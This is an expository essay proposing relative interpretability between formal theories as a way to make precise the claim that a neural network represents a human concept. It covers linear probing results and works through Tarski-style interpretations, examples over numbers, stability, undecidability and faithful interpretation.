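# Relative interpretability between formal theories as a model for translating AI concepts

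## Formal theories, neural networks and the question of translation

Researchers who study artificial neural networks often say that a network represents some human concept, such as diamonds, birth years or the truth of a sentence. Relative interpretability, a relation that logicians use to compare formal theories, offers one way to make such a claim precise. One theory interprets another when the second theory's language can be translated into the first's so that every theorem of the second becomes a theorem of the first. On this approach, "this network represents diamonds" becomes the claim that a theory describing the network's internal states interprets a theory setting out what people believe about diamonds.

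Without such an account, the claim usually rests on a correlation. A researcher shows the network many pictures and finds a number inside it that rises when a diamond is present. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, treats this as the least restrictive sense of "representation", in which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. This sense is common and useful in machine learning, but it is very broad. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement, and a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

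Correlation also can't account for mistakes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, take this point from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who imagined a mental state that dogs cause and that a horse in poor light sometimes causes too. The state could mean "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Likewise, if the number in the network that rises for diamonds also rises for cut glass in dim light, it may represent diamonds and sometimes be wrong, or represent "diamond or dimly lit cut glass" and never be wrong. The correlation, if it supports either reading, supports the second. Landau and Keren discuss one family of answers, on which a state means whatever evolution or learning gave it the function of indicating.

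Translation between theories suggests a different answer. People not only sort diamonds from other things but also believe that diamonds consist of carbon, that a diamond scratches glass, and that it stays the same diamond when someone carries it into the next room. If we interpret "diamond" as "diamond or dimly lit cut glass", the sentence about carbon becomes false. So one could require a translation to keep such sentences true as well as preserve the sorting.

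### Theories, structures and proof

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, with rules that determine which strings are sentences. The alphabet contains logical symbols ("not", "and", "if … then", "for all", "there exists", "equals") and non-logical symbols (names and predicates). The strings have no meaning on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) explains that meaning comes from a system of proof and an account of when sentences are true.

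The theory of strict orders is about as small as an interesting theory gets. It has one non-logical symbol, the two-place predicate $<$, and two axioms, which are the sentences that its proofs may take for granted:

$$\forall x\; \neg (x<x)$$

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall z\; \big((x<y \wedge y<z) \to x<z\big)$$

A simple theory of order, with $x<y$ read as "x comes before y", has two axioms: nothing comes before itself, and if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z. A theorem is any sentence that the rules of proof yield from the axioms. One theorem is that no two things come before each other. If $x<y$ and $y<x$, the second axiom gives $x<x$, which the first forbids. The proof does not depend on what $<$ means.

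A structure gives a theory's symbols their meaning. It consists of a collection of objects (the domain) and a choice of which objects each predicate holds of. "For all x" then means "for everything in the domain". For example, the domain could be the whole numbers, with $<$ meaning "smaller than", or sets of whole numbers, with $<$ meaning "is a proper subset of". Both axioms are true in both structures, so logicians call each structure a model of the theory. If $<$ instead means "smaller than or equal to" on the whole numbers, the first axiom fails, since 3 is equal to 3, and the structure is not a model. The Open Logic Project's *Models and Theories* uses a similar example to explain why axioms are useful. Whatever follows from the axioms is true in every model, so a single proof covers numbers, sets and all the other models.

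A theory is consistent if it proves no sentence together with its negation. One model is enough to show that a theory is consistent, because everything the theory proves is true in that model, and a sentence and its negation cannot both be true there.

"Complete" has two meanings. Kurt Gödel showed in 1930 that the rules of proof are complete, meaning that every sentence true in all models of the axioms has a proof. A *theory* is complete if it proves either the sentence or its negation for every sentence in its language. The theory of strict orders is incomplete. "Of any two different things, one comes before the other" is true of the whole numbers but false of sets ordered by strict inclusion, because neither {1} nor {2} is part of the other. The axioms therefore neither prove it nor refute it. The theory becomes complete if we add that sentence as an axiom, along with axioms that a third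 thing lies between any two and that there is no first or last thing, as Androma's *Completeness of Dense Linear Orders Without Endpoints* states. What people believe about diamonds is surely incomplete, and a translation has to preserve only what the theory proves.

### Networks, hidden states and probes

A neural network is a calculation done in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list from it, using constants adjusted during training. The list at a given layer is the network's hidden state for that input, and its numbers are called activations. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a language model handles the words "New Orleans is in". Each word or piece of a word becomes a list of numbers, each layer revises these lists, and the final list yields a probability for every possible next word.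 "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. In Llama-2-7B, an openly available language model from 2023, each hidden state has 4,096 unlabeled entries.

To look for a concept in these numbers, researchers commonly use a linear probe. They record the hidden state $a$ for many inputs, note the true value of the quantity they care about, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

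$$\hat f = w\cdot a + b$$

comes close to that value. The network stays as it was; only the probe learns. The human concept enters this procedure as a column of labels and in no other way. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which probes a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, is explicit about this: a concept of the relevant kind is a mapping from inputs to a fixed set of classes, for instance from a board to the number of empty targets on it. A mapping has no theorems. It fixes which boards count as "three empty targets" but contains no rule that filling one of them leaves two.

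Probes can mislead in two ways that matter here. First, a probe can succeed by reading a part of the hidden state that the network does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used 8,000 prompts to fit probes for people's birth years to hidden states of Llama-2-7B. They then changed the hidden state for one person (born in the 1920s, say) so that its value along the probe's direction matched the value for another person (born in the 1980s). If the network uses that direction, its prediction of the decade should move towards the 1980s.

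With ordinary least squares, the plainest way to fit a probe, the guess barely moved. The mean squared error was 13.7, in squared decades, which is exactly what the researchers got with no interference at all. A probe with a penalty on large weights cut the error to 7.1, although it was *worse* at reading off birth years (0.25 against 0.07, on a scale where the birth years have variance 1). Since Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, overfitting may explain some of that gap in reading accuracy. But they found the same reversal in a small network for which they could list every possible input up to a fixed length, so there was no sampling noise to fit. The cause is visible in the algebra. Along each principal direction of the data, least squares sets the weight to

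$$w = \frac{\text{covariance of activation and target}}{\text{variance of activation}}$$

so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a slight correlation.

A probe can also fail by finding the wrong property. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states, with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The property the probes had detected did not obey the rule that exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true.

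How bad this is for probing is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) correctly points out that a successful probe still shows that the hidden state carries correlational information, but this is "representation" only in the permissive sense. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. If so, that is encouraging for anyone who wants a logical test, because the test would measure something about networks.

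Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that an internal state should count as belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and actual use by the model. Coherence is the closest of these to logic. A method that finds belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also find belief in the two joined by "and" and disbelief in their negations, and it should give the same answer for two phrasings of the same fact.

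### The proposal and its direction

Relative interpretation turns this sort of requirement into a definition. Let the human theory be the set of sentences, in human vocabulary, that state how a concept behaves. Let the network theory be a set of statements about the network's internal states (which statements belong in it is a hard question of its own). The network represents the concept, on this proposal, if the network theory interprets the human theory. Each human term becomes a condition on hidden states, and the network theory must prove the translation of each human theorem. Enayat, in *Interpretations and Mathematical Logic*, writes the core of the logician's definition in one line, for a theory $U$ that a theory $V$ interprets by means of a translation $\tau$:

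$$U \vdash \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; V \vdash \varphi^{\tau}$$

Here $\vdash$ means "proves" and $\varphi^\tau$ is the translation of the sentence $\varphi$. In this case, $U$ is the human theory and $V$ is the network theory.

The direction matters because often one theory can interpret another but not the reverse. Enayat gives the standard example, in which set theory interprets arithmetic, since sets can play the part of numbers, but arithmetic does not interpret set theory. In the proposal, the network takes the role of set theory and the human theory takes the role of arithmetic. A network can therefore have the concept of a diamond however much other structure it contains that people have no words for. The opposite direction would require every statement about the hidden states to have a counterpart in human terms that the human theory can prove. This would mean giving a human account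 of the whole network, which is a much larger goal.

A competing way to compare people with machines uses patterns of similarity instead of terms and theorems. If people find a cat more like a dog than like a lorry, for example, researchers check whether the network's hidden states for the three show the same pattern. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys a large body of such work and acknowledges that similarity methods leave open how to assess whether two representations capture the same information about the world. A translation makes a more specific claim because it has to identify the condition on hidden states that stands for "diamond", so it can be wrong about diamonds in particular.

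Logic and machine learning use the word "interpretability" for different things. In logic it is a relation between theories, which either holds or fails whether or not anyone can understand the translation, even one a million symbols long. (Many logic textbooks also use "interpretation" for what the strict-order example called a structure.) In machine learning it is a field of research, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define as "the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do". The two senses meet where researchers label parts of a network. Barez and colleagues ask what it means to mark one part as a "borzoi detector", and worry that such labels reflect subjective human choices. The logical relation is a candidate standard for these labels, under which the label is right if the part of the network it names can take the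 place of "borzoi" in what people believe about borzois.

No founding paper sets out the whole proposal. The definition of relative interpretability comes from logic, where Alfred Tarski and his colleagues introduced it in 1953 to prove that certain theories are undecidable. Philosophy of science contributes the practice of asking whether two theories agree under translation. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, contribute the problem of locating human concepts inside an AI's model of the world. Machine-learning papers contribute the experiments and the notion of causal abstraction, which resembles an interpretation in some respects. These literatures developed mostly separately, as *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) notes about research on representation in general. Herrmann and Levinstein, for instance, take their coherence requirement from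 decision theory and formal epistemology, and connecting it to Tarski's definition is an extrapolation.

The proposal is useful only if it gives a test that some networks pass and others fail. It does not always give such a test, as the theory of strict orders shows. Suppose the human theory consists of the two axioms above, with $<$ read as "is a smaller number than", and a network takes in one numeral at a time. For any weights $w$, we can translate "x is smaller than y" as "the probe's output for x is smaller than its output for y". Both axioms then hold because the outputs are real numbers, which are already ordered, so every network passes, including one whose weights are random.

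Now suppose the network takes in two numerals together, and we translate "x is smaller than y" as "the probe's output for the pair (x, y) is positive". This time a network can fail to satisfy the axioms. For example, it fails if the probe's output is positive for (2, 7), (7, 9) and (9, 2), because the ordering is then circular.

A network that passes might still not be tracking size. Alphabetical order is also a strict order, so the axioms cannot exclude it, and adding a few facts about particular numbers may not exclude it either. For two, seven and nine, "has a name that comes later in the alphabet" agrees with "is a smaller number" in every case. The two relations differ once eight is included, because eight is smaller than nine but its name comes earlier in the alphabet.

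## How one theory is interpreted in another

Translating "x is a smaller number than y" as "the probe's output for x is smaller than its output for y" replaces one symbol with one condition. Most theories have several symbols, and they also contain claims about all things or some things, so the translator has to specify which things those are. Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson gave the general definition in *Undecidable Theories* (1953), and logicians still use it with a few extensions.

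Tarski had described the idea informally nine years earlier, in a passage that Heck (2018) quotes in *An Error in Tarski?*. Tarski assigns each term of one language a term of the other so that "assertible" sentences correspond to assertible sentences. Heck reads this as a relation between theories, since a language on its own has no theorems for a translation to preserve.

### The definition

Let $T$ be the theory we translate and $S$ the theory we translate it into. In the proposal about networks, $T$ is the human theory and $S$ is the network theory. A translation $\tau$ assigns a formula of $S$'s language to each non-logical symbol of $T$. A formula is like a sentence but may have gaps, marked by variables, as in "x is even". A two-place predicate such as $<$ gets a formula with two gaps.

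Names and function symbols need more care, because $S$ may not have any. Set theory, for example, has only the symbol $\in$ ("is an element of"). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interpretations*, a set of lecture notes that follows the 1953 book, translates addition into a three-place formula meaning "z is the sum of x and y", which I will write $\mathrm{Sum}(x,y,z)$. $S$ must then prove that any two numbers have exactly one sum. The name 0 likewise becomes a formula, and $S$ must prove that exactly one number satisfies it.

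The translation also needs a domain formula $\delta(x)$, which picks out the objects of $S$ that play the role of $T$'s objects. Everything else follows from four rules:

$$(\neg\varphi)^\tau = \neg(\varphi^\tau) \qquad (\varphi\wedge\psi)^\tau = \varphi^\tau\wedge\psi^\tau$$

$$(\forall x\,\varphi)^\tau = \forall x\,(\delta(x)\to\varphi^\tau) \qquad (\exists x\,\varphi)^\tau = \exists x\,(\delta(x)\wedge\varphi^\tau)$$

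The translation $\tau$ restricts quantifiers to a domain, so "for all x" becomes "for all x in the domain". This restriction is why the interpretation is called "relative". The translation $\tau$ is a relative interpretation of $T$ in $S$ if $S$ proves the translated sentence $\varphi^\tau$ for every theorem $\varphi$ of $T$.

Although $T$ has infinitely many theorems, it is enough to check that $S$ proves the translations of $T$'s axioms. Freire and Hamkins (2020) explain in *Bi-interpretation in weak set theories* that this works because the translation preserves logical structure. If $S$ proves the translations of "φ" and "if φ then ψ", it also proves the translation of "ψ", so a proof in $T$ turns into a proof in $S$ line by line. The theory $S$ must also prove that something satisfies $\delta$, because pure logic proves that something exists. *Weak essentially undecidable theories of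 hereditarily finite multisets* (2026) includes this condition in its definition.

MIT OpenCourseWare works through an axiom of arithmetic, $x+s(y)=s(x+y)$, where $s$ means "the next number after". First, we break up the nested expressions: if u comes next after y, v is the sum of x and u, w is the sum of x and y, and t comes next after w, then v is t. Then we replace each symbol:

$$\big(\mathrm{Next}(y,u)\wedge \mathrm{Sum}(x,u,v)\wedge \mathrm{Sum}(x,y,w)\wedge \mathrm{Next}(w,t)\big)\to v=t$$

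with "for all … in the domain" in front for each of the six variables. In set theory, 0 is usually the empty set, and the number after $y$ is the set that contains everything in $y$ and also $y$ itself. $\mathrm{Next}(y,u)$ is therefore short for $\forall z\,(z\in u\leftrightarrow(z\in y\vee z=y))$.

Without the four rules, any theory would interpret any other. We could send every theorem of $T$ to the sentence $1=1$, which $S$ proves whatever $S$ is about. The rules for "not" and "and" would exclude little on their own. Suppose $T$ has a model $M$, and we send each sentence to $1=1$ if it is true in $M$ and to $1\neq1$ if it is false. This map respects "not" and "and" (up to provable equivalence), and $S$ proves the image of every theorem of $T$. But the map has nothing to do with $S$'s objects, and the quantifier rules exclude it. With all four rules, the only free choices are the domain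 formula and the formula for each symbol. "Every diamond is hard" must then become a claim about every object in the domain that meets the condition for "diamond".

### Three examples with numbers

The natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …) sit inside the integers, so interpreting the first in the second only requires a formula that picks them out. Let $S$ be the set of all sentences about addition and multiplication that are true of the integers, and let $T$ be the same for the natural numbers. Enayat uses a theorem of Lagrange, according to which every natural number is a sum of four squares. For example, $7=4+1+1+1$. A negative number is never a sum of squares, so the domain formula can be

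$$\delta(x):\quad \exists a\,\exists b\,\exists c\,\exists d\;\; x=a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2$$

Addition and multiplication translate as themselves. Now consider the sentence "there is a least number", where $x\le y$ is short for "y is x plus a sum of four squares":

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\,x\le y$$

This is false of the integers, which go down forever. Its translation is

$$\exists x\,\big(\delta(x)\wedge\forall y\,(\delta(y)\to x\le y)\big)$$

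which is true of the integers, because 0 is the least sum of four squares. The reverse can happen too. "Every number has another number that cancels it to 0" is true of the integers but false once we restrict it to the domain.

Addition alone can't define the order of the integers, so the definition also needs multiplication. Enayat shows this by swapping every integer with its negative. The swap preserves all facts about addition, so a formula that uses only addition can't be true of 7 and false of −7. It does change facts about multiplication, since $1\times1=1$ but $(-1)\times(-1)$ is not $-1$.

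Going the other way, from the integers to the natural numbers, takes two extensions of the definition. The natural numbers include nothing that could naturally be called −2, but they do include pairs such as (0, 2), which we can read as "0 minus 2". So the first extension lets a tuple of $S$'s objects stand for one object of $T$. The domain formula then has several gaps, and each quantifier over $T$'s objects becomes a string of quantifiers. This creates a new problem, since (0, 2) and (1, 3) are different pairs but both should be −2. The second extension lets us translate "equals" as a formula of our choice. Open Logic Project's *Arithmetization* chooses

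$$(a,b)=^\tau(c,d)\quad\text{when}\quad a+d=b+c$$

and defines multiplication by

$$(a,b)\cdot(c,d)=(ac+bd,\;ad+bc)$$

which is what $(a-b)(c-d)$ gives if we multiply it out. To compute $-2\times3$, we take (0, 2) and (3, 0) and get

$$(0\cdot3+2\cdot0,\;\;0\cdot0+2\cdot3)=(0,6)$$

which stands for −6.

The formula that translates "equals" must be an equivalence relation, which means that everything equals itself, if x equals y then y equals x, and two things equal to a third equal each other. It must also be a congruence, which means that replacing a pair with an equal one never changes whether a translated statement is true. For example, (1, 3) also stands for −2 and (5, 2) also stands for 3. Their product is (11, 17), which equals (0, 6) because $11+6=17+0$. "The first number of the pair is even" can't translate any property of integers, because it is true of (0, 2) and false of (1, 3),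 though both pairs stand for −2. "The two numbers add up to an even number" is either true of both or false of both whenever two pairs are equal, and it translates "is even".

Sometimes the second extension is only a convenience. We could restrict the domain to pairs in which at least one number is 0, so that each integer has exactly one pair and "equals" keeps its usual meaning. The formula for addition becomes more complicated, because $(0,2)+(3,0)=(3,2)$ must then be reduced to $(1,0)$. Freire and Hamkins point out that in arithmetic we can always pick a least representative in this way, and can also code a pair of numbers as a single number.

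The third example interprets the complex numbers in the real numbers. A pair of reals $(a,b)$ stands for $a+bi$, pairs are equal only if they are identical, and multiplication is

$$(a,b)\cdot(c,d)=(ac-bd,\;ad+bc)$$

"Some number has square −1" is false of the reals. Its translation says that some pair of reals, multiplied by itself, gives (−1, 0):

$$\exists a\,\exists b\;\big(a^2-b^2=-1\;\wedge\;2ab=0\big)$$

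This is true of the reals, with $a=0$ and $b=1$. The example also works for theories. A field is a system of numbers with the usual addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A real closed field is a field in which the same sentences are true as in the reals. An algebraically closed field is one in which every polynomial equation of degree 1 or more has a solution, as in the complex numbers. Enayat notes that, by a theorem of Artin and Schreier, the construction with pairs turns any real closed field into an algebraically closed one. The theory of real closed fields therefore interprets the theory of algebraically closed fields.

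Both extensions matter for the proposal about networks. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B is already a tuple of 4,096 numbers. Many hidden states may also stand for the same diamond, depending on the sentence that mentions it, so "is the same diamond" would have to be a relation between hidden states rather than strict identity. The congruence requirement is then a test that a network can fail. If two states stand for the same diamond, and one satisfies the condition for "is in the safe", the other must satisfy it too. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly require a probe to give the same answer for two phrasings of one fact.

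*Piecewise Interpretations in Many-Sorted Logic* (2026) generalizes the definition further by allowing a domain with several parts, so that a pair might stand for one object and a triple for another. This could be useful if a network encoded diamonds one way in English text and another way in computer code. The formula for "equals" would then have to specify when the two encodings stand for the same diamond.

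### Models go the other way

An interpretation also turns each model of $S$ into a model of $T$. Start with a model $M$ of $S$, keep only the tuples that satisfy the domain formula, and count two tuples as one object if they satisfy the formula for "equals". Then let each predicate of $T$ hold of the objects that satisfy its translation. Friedman and Visser (2025), in *When Bi-interpretability implies Synonymy*, call the result an internal model. If we write it as $M^\tau$, the key fact is that for every sentence $\varphi$ of $T$'s language,

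$$\varphi \text{ is true in } M^\tau \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \varphi^\tau \text{ is true in } M$$

This is true by construction for the simplest sentences, and the four rules extend it to the rest. Because $S$ proves the translations of $T$'s axioms, those translations are true in $M$, so the axioms are true in $M^\tau$. The translation therefore turns formulas of $T$ into formulas of $S$, but it turns models of $S$ into models of $T$. For example, the translation with four squares turns sentences about natural numbers into sentences about integers, and it produces the model of natural numbers from the model of integers.

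In *The formalization of interpretability*, Joosten describes an interpretation as a uniform method for finding a model of one theory in any model of the other, meaning that the same method must work for every model. The pairs construction, for instance, also works for the real algebraic numbers, a much smaller real closed field consisting of the real solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients. Joosten uses this to explain why interpretations can be chained. If every model of $S$ contains a model of $R$, and every model of $R$ contains a model of $T$, then every model of $S$ contains a model of $T$.

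Interpreting a theory is different from interpreting a particular structure. Enayat notes that the field of rational numbers can't interpret the field of real numbers, because there are more reals than there are tuples of rationals. But the *theory* of the rationals can interpret the *theory* of real closed fields. Julia Robinson showed that a formula can pick out the integers among the rationals, and arithmetic on the integers can code the real algebraic numbers, which form a real closed field. The proposal about networks concerns theories, so a translation need only produce some structure in which the human theory is true, and that structure may be much smaller than the world people had in mind.

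### What an interpretation transfers

If $S$ is consistent, so is $T$. Suppose $T$ proved both $\varphi$ and $\neg\varphi$. Then $S$ would prove both $\varphi^\tau$ and $(\neg\varphi)^\tau$. The second is $\neg(\varphi^\tau)$, so $S$ would be inconsistent too.

Mathematicians used this argument before anyone had defined interpretations in general. In hyperbolic geometry, many lines through a point can fail to meet a given line, which contradicts Euclid. Enayat mentions Beltrami and Poincaré's interpretation of this geometry in Euclidean geometry. In one version, "point" means "point inside a certain circle", and "line" means either a diameter of that circle or an arc that meets it at right angles. A contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would therefore give a contradiction in Euclidean geometry. Kurt Gödel similarly interpreted set theory with the axiom of choice and the generalized continuum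 hypothesis in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which has neither axiom, by restricting the quantifiers to what he called the constructible sets.

A theory can be consistent relative to another without being interpretable in it. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which adds classes to ZF, is consistent if ZF is, but Enayat explains that ZF does not interpret it. GB has finitely many axioms, so an interpretation would use only finitely many axioms of ZF. ZF can prove that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent, so it would also prove that GB is consistent, and therefore that ZF is. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF can't prove this unless it is inconsistent. In arithmetic, however, consistency does help to build interpretations, and a later argument about networks uses this.

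Interpretations can also transfer undecidability from one theory to another, which is what Tarski wanted them for. A theory is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for any sentence, whether it is a theorem. A decidable theory $S$ can still interpret an undecidable theory $T$, because $S$ may prove the translation of a sentence that $T$ does not prove, and then an algorithm for $S$ gives the wrong answer about $T$. For example, the theory of groups, which are systems with one operation that can always be undone, is undecidable. The integers with addition are a group, and their theory interprets the theory of groups but is decidable. Stronger relations between theories rule out such cases.

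Tarski and his colleagues therefore used a stronger property. A consistent theory is *essentially* undecidable if every consistent theory that extends it in the same language is undecidable too. Suppose $T$ is essentially undecidable and a consistent theory $S$ interprets it. Let $T^*$ be the set of all sentences whose translations $S$ proves. $T^*$ contains every theorem of $T$ and is consistent because $S$ is. An algorithm that decided $S$ would also decide $T^*$, since we could translate a sentence and run the algorithm on the result. But no algorithm decides $T^*$, because $T$ is essentially undecidable. So $S$ is undecidable, and the same argument applies to every consistent extension of $S$.

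The usual choice for $T$ is Robinson's arithmetic, or Q, which has seven simple axioms about 0, the next number, addition and multiplication. Enayat cites Visser's result that a theory of sets with only two axioms can interpret Q: there is an empty set, and for any sets x and y there is a set that contains y and the elements of x. MIT OpenCourseWare adds that incompleteness transfers as well. Suppose a consistent theory interprets Q and a computer can list its axioms. If the theory were complete, we could decide any sentence by listing proofs until we reached a proof of the sentence or its negation. But the theory is undecidable, so it can't be complete.

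Even a weaker relation can transfer undecidability. $S$ *weakly* interprets $T$ if some consistent extension of $S$, in the same language, interprets $T$. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) gives an equivalent condition: for some translation, adding the translated axioms of $T$ to $S$ does not produce a contradiction. In the case of diamonds, the network theory would only have to be consistent with the translations of everything people believe about them, without having to prove that they scratch glass.

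If a consistent theory $S$ weakly interprets Q, it is undecidable. Because Q has finitely many axioms, we can combine their translations, together with the conditions on the domain, equality and functions, into a single sentence $A$. Adding $A$ to $S$ gives a consistent theory that interprets Q and is therefore undecidable. This larger theory proves a sentence $\varphi$ exactly when $S$ proves "if $A$ then $\varphi$", so an algorithm that decides $S$ would also decide the larger theory.

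*Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) names Tarski's proof that group theory is undecidable as a classic use of this method. Enayat lists Q as interpretable in group theory, but this can only be true in the weak sense. One group has a single element, which gives only one pair, one triple and so on, so an internal model built from it would have only one object. Q requires at least two, because 0 and 1 must be different. *Finding the limit of incompleteness I* (2019) reports a similar result of Cobham's, that any consistent theory that weakly interprets a theory called R is undecidable. R has infinitely many axioms, most of them individual facts such as $2+3=5$.

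A translation can also bring in information that $S$ does not contain. Logicians often let formulas mention particular objects, called parameters, that $S$'s language has no name for. Danyarova and Myasnikov (2025), in *Theory of Interpretations I. Foundations*, give the example of a real number $c$ whose digits no program can compute. Tarski proved that the theory of the reals with addition and multiplication is decidable. Adding a name for $c$ makes the theory undecidable, because a program that decided it could compute the digits of $c$. Yet the plain reals interpret the reals with a name for $c$ if the translation may use $c$ as a parameter. A probe's fitted weights are also constants from outside the network, so a translation that uses them may succeed partly because of the labels a researcher supplied.

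A translation can also change the meaning of the rest of the vocabulary. In 1944, Tarski argued that if a theory could interpret a second theory that defines truth for the first theory's sentences, the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") would reappear in the second theory. Heck shows this is wrong. Ali Enayat and Albert Visser had proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, interprets Peano arithmetic plus a theory of truth for arithmetic. No paradox follows because the translation changes the meaning of the arithmetic along with "true". The translation of "$A$ is true" is equivalent to $A^\tau$, the translation of $A$, which need not be equivalent to $A$ itself. Likewise, a condition on hidden states could obey every law of truth but apply to sentences whose other words no longer mean what people mean by them.

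### When there is no interpretation

Some theories do not interpret certain others. The reals interpret the complex numbers, but the theory of algebraically closed fields does not interpret the theory of real closed fields. The obstacle is the order on the reals, where $x<y$ means that $y$ is $x$ plus a non-zero square. Any interpretation would therefore need a formula about complex numbers that translates "$x$ is less than 0".

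Interpreting the real numbers in the complex numbers fails for a simple reason if each real number corresponds to a single complex number. In an algebraically closed field, every condition on one number reduces to polynomial equations combined with "not", "and" and "or". A polynomial has only finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere, so either finitely many numbers satisfy the condition or all but finitely many do. But the formula for "less than 0" would have to be true of infinitely many numbers (those for −1, −2, −3 and so on) and false of infinitely many others (those for 1, 2, 3 and so on).

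Ruling out pairs and longer tuples requires a more general idea. A theory is *unstable* if, in some model, there is a formula $\varphi$ and an infinite sequence of tuples $a_1,a_2,a_3,\ldots$ such that

$$\varphi(a_i,a_j)\text{ is true exactly when } i<j$$

and otherwise it is *stable*. The theory of real closed fields is unstable, with $x<y$ as the formula and 1, 2, 3, … as the sequence. Suppose a theory $S$ interprets an unstable theory $T$ and some model of $S$ has an internal model with such a sequence. Then the translated formula puts the corresponding tuples of $S$'s objects in order, so $S$ is unstable too. The theory of real closed fields is complete, so every one of its models contains a suitable sequence. But the theory of algebraically closed fields is stable, as Enayat notes, so it can't interpret the theory of real closed fields.

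Freire and Hamkins point out that the complex field interprets the reals once we add complex conjugation, which sends $a+bi$ to $a-bi$. The domain formula can then be "x equals its conjugate", which is true of exactly the real numbers.

*Rigid Theories* (2026) uses a 1996 theorem by Otero and colleagues, which implies that any infinite field definable in the reals is a copy of the reals or of the complex numbers. This limit matters for networks because their activations are real numbers. Real numbers are already ordered, so stability can't rule out a translation into a theory about activations, but undecidability sometimes can. Many networks compute each layer using only addition, multiplication and a rule that replaces negative numbers with 0. The language of real closed fields can express these operations and the stored weights. If the network theory consisted only of what follows from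 the weights and the laws of real arithmetic, Tarski's algorithm would decide it, so it could not interpret Q. A human theory that included Q's laws for whole numbers would then have no interpretation in the network theory, no matter how well the network did arithmetic.

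## Faithful, mutual and reversible translations

An interpretation of $T$ in $S$ guarantees only that theorems of $T$ translate to theorems of $S$. $S$ may also prove the translation of a sentence that $T$ leaves open, and there may be no interpretation of $S$ in $T$. Logicians have several stronger relations that close these gaps. They are easiest to compare with an example in which Tess holds $T$, Sam holds $S$, and the two want to know whether they agree.

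### Faithful interpretation

In everyday English a "faithful" translation keeps the meaning, so writers sometimes call any translation that preserves theorems faithful. The logical term is narrower. Engler (2018), in *Does relative interpretation preserve meaning?*, defines an interpretation as faithful if the implication runs both ways:

$$T \vdash \varphi \;\Leftrightarrow\; S \vdash \varphi^{\tau}$$

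Suppose Tess holds the theory of strict orders, Sam holds all the truths about whole numbers, and we translate "comes before" as "is smaller than". This is an interpretation, because Tess's axioms, once translated, are true of whole numbers. But Sam can also prove the translation of "of any two different things, one comes before the other", which Tess's theory leaves open. If Sam inferred Tess's views by translating his theorems back into her language, he would credit her with an opinion she doesn't hold. If the interpretation were faithful, he would always get her commitments right.

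If $T$ is complete and $S$ is consistent, every interpretation of $T$ in $S$ is faithful. When $T$ doesn't prove $\varphi$, it proves $\neg\varphi$, so $S$ proves $\neg\varphi^\tau$ and can't also prove $\varphi^\tau$. Faithfulness also rules out the mismatch between groups and integers, because an algorithm that decides $S$ can then decide $T$ through the translation.

For a network, faithfulness would mean that the network theory proves a translated sentence about diamonds only if the human theory proves the original. This may be the wrong requirement if the network has learned facts that people don't know.

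### Mutual interpretability and Feferman's theorem

Two theories are mutually interpretable if each interprets the other. Tess and Sam can then each find a reading of the other's theory that they accept, but may still disagree. For example, Gödel's constructible sets make ZF mutually interpretable with ZF plus the axiom of choice and the generalized continuum hypothesis. Engler notes that ZF is also mutually interpretable with ZF plus the negations of the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. Since interpretations can be chained, a theory that asserts the continuum hypothesis and a theory that denies it can each interpret the other.

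Solomon Feferman proved in 1960 that Peano arithmetic (PA) interprets PA + $\neg\mathrm{Con}$, which is PA plus the sentence "PA is inconsistent", even though that sentence is false. PA can express its own consistency because we can code proofs as numbers. $\mathrm{Con}$ is the claim that no number codes a proof of $0=1$ from PA's axioms.

Feferman, in *My route to arithmetization*, recalls that the logician Per Lindström told him of a much shorter proof in 1996. It combines two facts:

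- If a theory's axioms can be listed by a computer, then PA plus the statement that the theory is consistent interprets the theory. This is Gödel's completeness theorem carried out inside arithmetic, with numbers as the objects of the model.
- PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is PA + $\neg\mathrm{Con}$. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, also carried out inside arithmetic.

Now consider two cases. If $\mathrm{Con}$ holds, then PA + $\neg\mathrm{Con}$ is consistent, so there is a domain formula and a formula for each symbol that make its axioms true. Let $\mathrm{Sum}_1$ be the formula for addition. If $\neg\mathrm{Con}$ holds, the ordinary numbers already satisfy PA + $\neg\mathrm{Con}$, and every symbol can keep its usual meaning. PA doesn't prove which case holds, but a single translation covers both:

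$$\mathrm{Sum}^\tau(x,y,z):\quad \big(\mathrm{Con}\wedge \mathrm{Sum}_1(x,y,z)\big)\;\vee\;\big(\neg\mathrm{Con}\wedge x+y=z\big)$$

The domain formula and the other symbols follow the same pattern. PA proves the translated axioms in either case, so it proves them outright.

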